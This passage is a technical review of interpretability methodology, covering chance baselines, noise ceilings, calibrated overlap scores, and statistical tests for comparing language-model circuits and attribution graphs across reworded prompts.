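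The chance level also depends on what counts as a candidate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small by varying the search method and its settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. Two random sets of 50 connections share 0.08 connections on average if drawn from all 32,491, but 5.4 if drawn from the 464. The second figure is fairer, because a connection that no search selects can't produce an accidental match. For attribution graphs, a sensible pool is the set of features active on at least one prompt in the study, not the millions in the dictionary.

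Some features are also far more likely to appear than others. Suppose 50 features are active on nearly every prompt and both graphs contain them. One graph has 50 other features and the other has 30, drawn from the remaining 950 candidates. By chance, the graphs have only 1.6 of these in common on average, but their Jaccard index is 51.6/128.4, or 0.40. That is eight times the chance level given by the simple formula, even though the graphs share almost nothing specific to their prompts.

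### Baselines that resemble real graphs

A size-matched baseline draws random sets of the same sizes as the real ones and gives every candidate the same probability. A score-weighted baseline makes high-scoring candidates more likely, which accounts for features that appear everywhere. A permutation baseline keeps all the values in a graph and shuffles which feature each one belongs to. It is the natural choice for rankings and influence shares, which have no simple formula for their chance level.

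Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the choice of random baseline can reverse a conclusion. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and type and compared the two models' ten highest-scoring groups. On proofs that both models got right, the Jaccard index between these sets was 0.163. Size-matched random sets averaged 0.126 (p = 0.04), which suggests that the models share some structure. Score-weighted random sets averaged 0.155 (p = 0.32), so the overlap was about what one would expect from two models in which the same common groups tend to score highly.

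Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits twice from the same model and got a Jaccard index of 0.78–0.80. For the sparse model, random sets reached 0.75–0.77, probably because the candidate lists were short. If there are only 12 candidates, two random sets of ten share 8.3 on average, for an index of about 0.71. In the ordinary model the chance level was about 0.6, and repeated extraction beat it by 0.17–0.18. The same raw score was therefore good evidence of repeatability in the ordinary model but almost none in the sparse one. The order of the groups was more informative, with a rank-biased overlap of 0.86–0.88 in both models, against about 0.4 after shuffling.

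A baseline can't reveal a flaw in how the circuits were ranked. When Sheng and Fu compared the top ten attention heads of the ordinary and sparse models, the Jaccard index was 0.67. Many heads had the same score, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. With ties broken at random, the index fell to 0.03. A baseline that allowed for heads with many connections had given 0.25, so comparing the original result with it would not have exposed the flaw.

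Even a correct random-graph baseline can be too easy to beat. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, with one gradient-based search and the top 10% of components, circuits for any two of six tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a Jaccard index of 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for indirect object identification and Boolean logic were identical. In that setting, an index of 0.7 between two wordings of one task would mean very little. A study should therefore also report the overlap between graphs for unrelated tasks in the same format, and use it as the lower reference point if it claims that two wordings share something specific to their task.

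### The calibrated score

With both reference points measured, a researcher can place any similarity between them:

calibrated score = (observed − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

The score is 0 at the chance level and 1 at the ceiling. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) similarly places the scores of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activity, between a floor and a ceiling.

Suppose the chance level is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.70. A prompt and its paraphrase have an overlap of 0.46, and the pair of prompts the researcher cares about has an overlap of 0.40.

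| Comparison | Raw overlap | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure repeated with nothing changed | 0.70 | 1 |
| Prompt and paraphrase | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Pair of interest | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Random graphs | 0.05 | 0 |

The raw score of 0.40 overstates how much of the graph changed, because 0.30 of the missing 0.60 is noise that would appear in any repeat. The paraphrase produces 0.24 of the remaining 0.30 without any change of meaning. If the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit of interest does, wording accounts for about 80% of that remaining difference. Only 0.06 is left for a change in computation, and that may be within the margin of error.

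The paraphrase's 80% share of the drop doesn't depend on the chance level. If the researcher set the chance level from unrelated tasks, with an overlap of 0.30, the calibrated scores would fall to 0.40 and 0.25, but the paraphrase would still account for 0.24 of the 0.30 drop from the ceiling. Changing the ceiling has a much larger effect. With a ceiling of 0.50, the paraphrase would explain only 0.04 of a 0.10 drop, and most of the change would need another explanation. The chance level is also easy to simulate, so the effort should go into measuring the ceiling.

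The calibrated score also becomes useless when the chance level and the ceiling are close together. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model, chance overlap is 0.77 and repeated extraction gives about 0.80, so a shift of 0.03 in the raw overlap would move the calibrated score from 0 to 1.

### Ceilings for circuits found over many prompts

Neuroscientists use a ceiling because a brain's response to the same picture varies between trials. *How High Is 0.6?* describes this "noise ceiling" as the part of the response that repeats across identical trials, which no model of the brain can exceed. For a circuit found over many prompts, the equivalent is to split the prompts randomly in half, find a circuit on each half, and compare the two circuits.

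In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used Haklay and colleagues' position-aware method to find the connections behind a language model's rating of a text from 1 to 5. For each model and task, they split the examples in half ten times and compared the top 100 connections from the two halves. Random sets of connections overlapped by less than 7%.

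The ceilings varied widely. On restaurant and business reviews, the halves shared 78% for Qwen2.5-14B and 22% for Gemma-3-12B, with the same number of examples. Increasing the number of examples for Gemma from 145 to 500 raised its ceiling to 47%. A new comparison therefore needs its own measured ceiling, not one taken from another model, another task or a larger data set.

Feldhus and colleagues then reworded the prompts for three tasks and two models. One version changed only the instruction, for example from a question about how acceptable a sentence is to a command to rate it. The other also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". In their leading example, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether one statement follows from another. With the instruction reworded, the top 200 connections overlapped with the original ones by 74.9%, compared with a split-half ceiling of 65–70%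 and a chance level below 5%. The table gives all six cases at 100 connections. The calibrated scores in brackets assume a chance level of 5%.

| Model and task | Split halves | Instruction reworded | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6% | 67.6% (0.89) | 50.0% (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity of sentences | 75.2% | 59.6% (0.78) | 31.6% (0.38) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whether a statement follows | 61.7% | 74.0% (1.22) | 48.2% (0.76) |
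| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9% | 56.2% (1.71) | 34.1% (0.97) |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity of sentences | 77.2% | 59.4% (0.75) | 45.6% (0.56) |
| Gemma-3-12B, whether a statement follows | 64.8% | 53.6% (0.81) | 43.1% (0.64) |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This probably understates the effect of wording slightly, because in four of the six cases the reworded circuit was 8 to 18 points below the ceiling. Renaming the labels had a much clearer effect. The lowest overlap after renaming was 17.7%, for sentence similarity at 50 connections. Circuits for different judging tasks overlap by 24–49%, so the new labels changed this circuit at least as much as a new task would have.

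Two of the calibrated scores are above 1, which a true ceiling wouldn't allow. Circuits found on half the examples are noisier than circuits found on all of them. The original and reworded circuits probably also come from the same underlying sentences and share those sentences' quirks, while the two halves have no sentences in common. A fairer test would find the original circuit on one half and the reworded circuit on the other, so that both comparisons use the same amount of data and neither has shared examples.

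The same kind of mistake is common with brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) cites work showing that researchers often treat split-half reliability as the highest correlation a model could achieve, when it is a limit on the share of variance explained. If two halves of a recording correlate at 0.64, a perfect model could correlate with either half at √0.64 = 0.8, because the model's predictions have no noise. Two circuits are both noisy, so the repeat similarity is the right ceiling for comparing them, but only if the noise is the same.

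When the similarity is a correlation, such as one between the scores of all the connections, the Spearman–Brown formula can correct for halving the data. If the reliability is r, using n times as many prompts should raise it to

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A correlation of 0.6 between halves implies 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75 for the full set. The Jaccard index has no such general formula.

A ceiling also applies to only one search method. When Feldhus and colleagues kept the prompts and model fixed but calculated the scores with different gradient rules, the top 200 connections overlapped by 42% on average. In a smaller comparison with ACDC's one-at-a-time search, the overlap was 2–5%. If two papers use different methods to find circuits for two wordings, comparing those circuits would therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods.

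### Resampled, new and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran a broader study of how much circuits vary when the data changes. They used a gradient-based method to find circuits in three small models on three standard tasks. In one condition they built 100 data sets by bootstrap, drawing prompts from the original set with replacement. In another they generated new prompts of the same kind, and in a third they paraphrased the existing ones. The average Jaccard index between circuits, over all models and tasks, was 0.561 for bootstrap, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases.

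Those averages don't cover the same cases, because the subject-verb agreement task had no paraphrases. The table leaves that task out.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect objects | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
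| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap results look too low to serve as the ceiling or to show that paraphrasing matters less than chance variation in the prompts. Resampling a data set should disturb a circuit about as much as drawing a new set of the same size. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, they disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits found with new prompts. The conditions probably differed in something besides the resampling, such as the amount of data.

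New prompts are a better reference, and on average paraphrases gave circuits that were not noticeably less stable than those from new prompts. But on the later-year task, paraphrases gave less stable circuits than new prompts for one version of Llama and far more stable ones for the other. The evidence is consistent with mild rewording changing these circuits little beyond ordinary noise, but it doesn't establish this for any particular model and task.

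Much of the noise comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean. With the fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because the search applies a cut-off, small differences in the averages then make connections appear or disappear.

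### Ceilings for the graph of a single prompt

An attribution graph for one prompt has no data to split, and repeating the trace would put the ceiling close to 1, so any edit would look important. A more useful ceiling has to come from changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed used to train the dictionary of features or a trivial detail of the prompt.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the effect of the seed by testing how much of one seed's graph can be rebuilt from the other's, for graphs built from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Matching features one to one recovers only 0.22 of the graph, measured by its squared norm. Only a fifth of the feature directions in one dictionary closely match a single direction in the other. If each feature can instead be a combination of several from the other dictionary,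 the recovered share rises to 0.57, which is higher than for any random or shuffled mapping tested.

The same comparison gives 0.85 when only one seed's graph is limited to its selected features, and 0.47 when both graphs are. So the two dictionaries contain much of the same information, and much of the disagreement comes from which features each graph keeps. Pruning thresholds are again creating differences, here between two descriptions of the same model on the same prompts.

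Matching by individual features can also distort the ceiling. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained two transcoders that differed only in their seed, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other transcoder. Under most settings, more than half of the shared features closely matched single neurons in the model, and making the transcoders larger added few new features that were stable across seeds. An overlap score restricted to shared features would therefore tend to measure how well the graphs match on single neurons.

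A ceiling set by comparing graphs of a single prompt from two transcoder seeds is too low for most comparisons of wording. Researchers usually trace both prompts with the same transcoder, so the two graphs share a dictionary and might be more alike than the two seeds' graphs even if the computation changes a lot. A second transcoder is more useful for repeating the whole comparison. If the pair of interest is further apart than the paraphrases under both transcoders, the result doesn't depend on the particular features in one dictionary.

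Trivial edits, such as an extra space, a blank line before the prompt, or a capital letter at the start, are better for setting the ceiling itself. There seem to be no published measurements of this kind for attribution graphs, so a researcher has to make them for each model and transcoder. Several edits are better than one, because even line breaks can change what a model computes, as in Venkatesh's counting experiment. The output probabilities should stay nearly the same after each edit. The average overlap across these edits is the ceiling, and the spread roughly shows how small a difference the method can detect.

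### Fixed cut-offs

Some guidelines set a threshold in advance instead of making these measurements. Mechanistic Validity, a website that proposes standards for interpretability research, does this for circuits tested on paraphrases. Its *D08 — Prompt Paraphrase Robustness* divides the standard deviation of the circuit's faithfulness scores across paraphrases by their mean. A result below 0.05 means the circuit is "highly robust", and one above 0.3 means it depends on surface cues. An alternative measure divides the worst faithfulness score by the best, with anything above 0.9 counting as consistent.

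These thresholds are simple to apply but can mislead in both directions. A useless circuit that scores 0.10 on every paraphrase counts as highly robust because its score never varies. A good circuit can fail because of ordinary noise. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity gives an example of a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.06 when the prompts are resampled. The ratio of 0.07 exceeds the 0.05 threshold even though no prompt has been reworded. The same page recommends random and untrained baselines, split-half reliability and bootstrap intervals, which would fix most of the problems with the paraphrase test.

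Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. One of their own eight combinations of model and task meets this threshold. The threshold is a useful warning against trusting a single circuit, but it is a weak test of similarity because it ignores chance overlap. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model, random sets reach 0.77, so an index just above 0.8 would pass while barely exceeding chance. Researchers should instead decide beforehand how large a calibrated difference would matter for their claim.

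### What counts as one observation

An attribution graph may contain hundreds of features, but they all come from one run on one prompt, and a single change early in the model can affect many of them, so they aren't independent observations. For a claim about how a model handles statements and questions, the sample size is the number of prompts, or better, the number of underlying items. Comparing the Dallas statement with the Dallas question gives one observation, however large the graphs are.

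Several versions of the same item also count for less than the same number of independent items. Suppose a researcher uses 20 cities with five paraphrases each, and results for the same city correlate at 0.5. The 100 comparisons are then equivalent to about 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 33, independent ones. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) handles a similar problem well. It trains models so that fewer connections carry a given behaviour, and covers four behaviours, eight models and three random seeds. Its statistical tests treat the 32 combinations of behaviour and model as independent, rather than the 96 runs, because runs that differ only in seed share a model and data.

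A comparison based on one pair of circuits can easily be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found under the same input condition with circuits found under different ones, in five Pythia models. The average Jaccard index was higher within a condition in every model, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. A researcher who compared one random pair of each kind would find the pair from different conditions more similar 15% to 35% of the time. In the model with the weakest effect, an 80% chance of detecting the difference required five circuits per condition.

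### Intervals and significance tests

A clustered bootstrap gives a confidence interval that accounts for these dependencies. In the example with 20 cities, the researcher draws a sample of 20 cities with replacement and keeps all the paraphrases, trivial edits and targeted edits of each city together. For each sample, the researcher recalculates the calibrated scores along with the chance level and the ceiling, because those two are also estimates. The middle 95% of the results from several thousand samples form the interval.

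Sheng and Fu compute bootstrap intervals over 16 entries, each pairing a task with a type of graph. Several entries come from the same task, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Resampling whole tasks would be safer, though with so few tasks any interval would be rough.

A permutation test is often enough to test whether a targeted edit changes the graph more than rewording does. For each city, the researcher has one graph distance for the targeted edit and one for the matched paraphrase. If the kind of edit made no difference, the two labels within each city would be interchangeable. The test swaps them in every possible combination and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. With ten cities there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so if the targeted edit has the larger effect in every city, the one-sided p-value is about 0.001. With four cities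 the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

As in the dead salmon study, testing many tasks or features separately requires a correction for multiple comparisons. In Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions from the sparse model, one of 18 comparisons in one set of prompts had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, which is about as many as expected by chance.

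Functional tests can be calibrated too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one variant of a task and runs them on another. On one variant, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the circuit from a second variant reached only 39%. Bootstrap noise was about 5 points, so the 54-point gap is clearly real. In the other direction, the gap was only 12 points, with noise of about 6. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46, within the range of averages for variants of the same task in this study (0.30 to 0.66), so the overlap alone would not have revealed the failure.

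### Showing that nothing changed

Many interesting claims are negative, such as that the model processes both wordings in the same way, or that a targeted edit changes the graph no more than a paraphrase does. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't support such a claim, because a study with too few prompts can produce one even when there is a real difference. Sheng and Fu say that failing to reject chance is not an equivalence test.

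An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim of no change. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 0.10 in the calibrated score. The claim holds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.10 and 0.10. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit.

Suppose the average difference between the targeted edit and the paraphrase is 0.02. If the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, the data support the claim that the two kinds of edit have nearly the same effect. If it runs from −0.15 to 0.19, the difference is still not significant, but the targeted edit could have a substantial effect that the study was too small to find. If the average were instead 0.05, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08, the difference would be statistically significant but still too small to matter.

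The researcher has to base the equivalence limit on the claim being tested and set it before seeing the graphs. If trivial edits alone move the calibrated score by 0.15 from one prompt to the next, showing equivalence within 0.10 will take many prompts. A researcher who can trace only a few should say that the question is open.

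## What rewording does to circuits and attribution graphs

*Prompt PerturbAItions* reports how attribution graphs change between versions of a prompt, as do Birardi and Paulo, but neither measures how much of a graph stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. The evidence is better for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, because researchers have repeated their circuit searches on similar prompts, and have taken circuits found with one kind of prompt and run them on another.

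### Graphs with one word added

*Prompt PerturbAItions* uses 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC-Easy (elementary science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (academic subjects). The researchers added one word to the end of each question, either polite, random (such as "banana") or toxic, with three grades of toxicity. They built attribution graphs for Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the quarter of nodes with the most stable activations to the quarter with the most variable. The table gives average values for ARC-Easy.

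| Added word | Activation, stable nodes | Activation, variable nodes | Influence, stable nodes | Influence, variable nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.051 | 3.40 | 0.86 |
| Polite | 0.168 | 0.106 | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.190 | 0.130 | 2.52 | 1.32 |
| Highly toxic | 0.172 | 0.134 | 2.58 | 1.46 |

The researchers suggest that adding a polite word may redirect computation away from stable reasoning and towards features that are sensitive to wording. The average activation of the variable nodes more than doubled, but from a very low base. It rose by only 0.055, while that of the stable nodes fell by 0.112.

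That is odd for nodes selected for their stability. One possible reason is that the selection measures variance across the altered prompts, so a node counts as stable if its activation drops by the same amount whichever word is added. Normalisation could also contribute, because the researchers normalise activations within each graph before selecting nodes. If the averages in the table use the normalised values, strong new features could lower every other feature's value without any change in what the model does with the question.

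The most active features suggest that much of the change comes from the new text itself. For polite prompts, these were features for "please" or "kindly", and for random prompts, they were features for words like "banana". The same feature was often the most active for unrelated questions.

Random words also serve as a control for tone. They raised the activation of the variable nodes to 0.130, almost as much as highly toxic words did (0.134), so most of the increase came from adding any word at all. On ARC-Easy, activation also rose with the grade of toxicity. The regression coefficient for this extra effect on variable nodes was 0.367 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.011 on GSM8K and 0.030 on MMLU.

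Influence is a slightly better test because the researchers didn't use it to select the nodes. It changed by an average of 40% in stable nodes, 45% in random ones and 49% in variable ones. These gaps are small, and on MMLU influence changed less in variable nodes than in stable ones. Influence also isn't independent of the selection, since a feature's outgoing edges get heavier as the feature becomes more active.

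Adding a random word still lowered Gemma's accuracy from 24% to 16%, although Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy didn't change significantly. In this test, the models had to answer with a single token straight after the added word. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. To show that the new features cause the errors, a researcher would need to suppress the "banana" features and see whether the right answers return. The paper leaves such interventions to future work.

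### A phrasing test that seems to compare different facts

In a test that sounds closer to what is needed, Birardi and Paulo wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer for each of 97 items, such as a city or a book character. They traced a graph for each prompt in Gemma-2 2B. For state capitals, they report a mean Jaccard index of 0.465 between the graphs' feature sets, well above chance.

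However, the published figure for states doesn't appear to be the overlap between rewordings. It rests on 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to pick two different states from 50. Comparing five wordings of each state's prompt would give ten pairs per state, or 500 in total.

| Type of question | Pairs | Jaccard, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 |
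| Authors of books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 |
| Founders of companies | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| First names of painters | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 |

The other counts fit the same pattern, matching the number of possible pairs among 21, 14 and 12 items. Together with the 50 states, those items add up to exactly 97. The appendix calls the pairs "entity pairs", so 0.465 probably measures something like the swap from Dallas to Oakland, not the change from a statement to a question.

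Read this way, 0.465 is still a useful baseline. If graphs for different states already share almost half of their features, a paraphrase's graph has to overlap with the original's by clearly more than that before anyone can say that it preserves something specific to Texas. Each item has five prompts, so the researchers should also be able to make the missing measurement by comparing the graphs within each item and then comparing the result with the table.

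Overlap is higher in early layers, which suggests an effect of shared wording. Early features tend to respond to particular words, and prompts about different states have many words in common, so shared text alone could produce the higher overlap. Birardi and Paulo instead describe the early features as a backbone that different items share.

The attribution graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features, while 55 appear only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland, which gives a Jaccard index of 148/265, or 0.56. This pair is more similar than about 93% of pairs of states. Of the shared features, 29 received different labels in the two graphs, and 15 of those were labelled "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. A comparison that matched nodes by label would wrongly count these shared features as differences.

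In the part of the test that seems to concern rewording, the token on which a feature was most active was the same across wordings 85–98% of the time. This suggests that features keep their meaning when the phrasing changes, but it doesn't show how many of them stay in the graph.

### Circuits found from other versions of a prompt

Wu and Barez searched for the connections that explain GPT-2 small's answer to a single indirect object identification prompt. The circuit found from the prompt itself failed to reproduce the model's preference for the right name, but small circuits found from other versions of the prompt did reproduce it. In this task, what Wu and Barez call paraphrases are other prompts from the same data set with different names, places or objects, so the experiment changes the content and mostly keeps the task.

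For another prompt, they compared seven circuits of 500 connections each: one from the prompt itself, five from other versions of it, and one from an average over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared the same 66 connections, which is only 13% of each circuit but far more than chance would produce. In a related analysis, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of about 0.3. If that holds here, two circuits share about 230 connections. Drawing each circuit at random from a pool of about 1,080 connections would produce that much overlap between pairs, but only about five connections would appear in all seven.

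A further 23 connections were missing only from the circuit found on the original prompt. The search probably missed them, because it scores connections with gradients, which are noisy on a single prompt, and ignores how connections work in combination. A researcher who compared that circuit with any of the others might instead conclude that the model had processed the original prompt differently.

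The multiple-choice experiments used real paraphrases. GPT-4o reworded each question nine times, and Wu and Barez found a circuit for each of the ten versions, then kept the one that best matched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answer to the original question. With 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the model, the best circuit had an average NDF of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Circuits found only from the original question needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

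A circuit found from one wording can work very well on another, although the best of ten circuits is weak evidence of how well a typical one transfers. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. Adding random noise to the original question's scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases worked better. Part of the benefit of rewording may therefore come from perturbing an imprecise search.

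### Changing the words and repeating the search

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeats the circuit search on the same kind of input, which gives a ceiling for comparing circuits from different inputs. It uses a simple copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. Four conditions each used words from one band, and a fifth used words from all four. In each model, the researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with newly generated prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

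This comparison shows how different two circuits can look when the task is the same. It is simpler than a test of paraphrases, because the bands vary the words and keep only the task fixed.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
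| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Pythia-1.4B circuits from the same word-frequency band have an overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Word frequency affects which connections the search selects, but it accounts for very little of the mismatch.

The researchers also removed the ten words in the middle of the prompt, which changes its length but not the copying rule. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the short and standard prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.539, slightly below the 0.557 for different bands, so nearly half of their combined connections were in only one of the two circuits. Each circuit still worked almost as well on the other prompt length. The circuit found on short prompts was 83% accurate on short prompts and 80% accurate on standard ones,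 and the circuit found on standard prompts was 92% accurate on standard prompts and 89% accurate on short ones.

### The transfer test

The accuracy columns above come from a transfer test, which runs a circuit found on one kind of prompt on another kind. For two wordings i and j, a researcher finds a circuit on each, C_i and C_j, and measures their faithfulness f on new prompts D_j in wording j. The loss from using the wrong wording's circuit is

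loss(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

Both terms use the same prompts because some wordings are harder than others for any circuit. Suppose the circuit for Dallas-style statements scores 0.90 on statements and 0.68 on questions, while the circuit found on questions scores 0.70 on questions. The loss is then 0.02, the difference between the two circuits on questions, and not 0.22, the first circuit's drop from statements to questions.

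The researcher then swaps the two wordings and also repeats the search on each. If a second circuit found on questions scores 0.65 on them, a loss of 0.02 is well within the noise of the search.

The result also depends on how the test removes the rest of the model. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, doing this raised the accuracy of a small set of shared connections from about 12% to about 97%. With so many extra connections left in place, almost any two circuits would appear to do the same thing, so it is especially important here to test a circuit at the level at which it was proposed, as Miller and colleagues advise.

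A successful transfer is more convincing if the same procedure can also detect a real difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checks this with small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. The rules were to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the copying rule relied on attention heads and the memorised rule on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and their accuracy fell to 58% on the other rule. This check is useful, but the two rules are likely to differ much more than most pairs of wordings do.

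### Noise, interchangeable connections or separate mechanisms

Different circuits for two wordings can have at least three explanations, and each makes different predictions.

| Test | One mechanism, found noisily | Interchangeable connections | Wording-specific mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between wordings, compared with repeated searches on one wording | About the same | The same or lower | Clearly lower |
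| Running each circuit on the other wording | Little loss | Little loss | Clear loss |
| Repeating the search | Connections found for only one wording rarely recur | They may or may not recur | Many recur |
| Adding one wording's own connections to an incomplete circuit | Little benefit | Helps both wordings | Helps mainly that wording |

The copying results rule out strongly separate mechanisms for common and rare words, at least at the level of attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits transferred well, and of the connections found in only one condition, only 1–2% appeared in all three runs of the search. The researchers also copied the internal activity at the last position of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. This worked as well across bands as within one.

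But noise alone doesn't explain everything. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections found in all five conditions were too few to do the task and reached only about 12% accuracy. Adding the connections found in only one band raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by only one point. So the connections that seemed specific to one band helped about equally on all of them.

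The model didn't depend on those particular connections either, since a circuit of the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the accuracy without them. The best explanation is that some connections can stand in for others, and small differences in the input affect which ones the search keeps. The size of this effect depends on the replacement values, though. The gain on the same band was 14 points with mean ablation, and the larger models barely worked with zero ablation.

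The evidence fits one shared copying mechanism with some interchangeable parts better than several complete and independent ones. If the model had several, removing one circuit should leave another able to do the task. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below half a percent for the rest. The corrupted replacement values may have contributed to this drop by giving the model misleading information.

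### Evidence for separate mechanisms

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reaches a different conclusion using similar tests. It covers four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers varied each task's syntax (such as active or passive voice), complexity (such as two or three people) or domain (such as names or single letters). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, tested it on 200 other prompts, and counted a transfer as a failure if the score dropped by more than the noise in the test scores.

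| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median edge Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Circuits transferred in both directions for fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. The Jaccard index was almost no help in identifying these pairs, since their median overlap was nearly the same as that of pairs whose circuits transferred in only one direction. Median overlap was lower for pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, but there were only seven of them.

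Some failures were large. In one set of prompts, Qwen had to recall an object from a list of eight. The circuit for the first object scored 0.93 when the question was about that object and 0.27 when it was about the last one. Overlap and transfer declined steadily as the two positions got further apart. That looks like a real difference in how the model finds the object, but these prompts weren't paraphrases of each other because they asked about different objects.

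The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The researchers then grouped the prompts from these pairs by their patterns of connection scores, without using labels for which variant each prompt came from. The groups largely separated the two variants for all seven pairs. For four pairs, circuits found on different groups also clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a similar boundary for two of the seven pairs, so the grouping results are moderate support for separate mechanisms.

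The same paper shows why finding a single faithful circuit for both wordings wouldn't show that the model uses the same mechanism for each. On Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Yet a circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. A circuit found on a mix of statements and questions could likewise combine two mechanisms and still get a high score.

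### Why the results disagree

The two studies agree on their most similar tasks. Continuing a repeated sequence is a copying task, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. The failures come from tasks whose variants changed more than the wording, for example by adding a third person or asking about a different position in a list. Part of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as rewording.

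They also measure success differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts how often the circuit's top answer is right, while *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures faithfulness as how much of the full model's logit difference remains in the circuit. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits in the full model, by 1 in the circuit and by 0 in the empty circuit. The circuit could be 100% accurate while its faithfulness is 0.33. Measuring accuracy therefore makes small changes in mechanism easier to miss.

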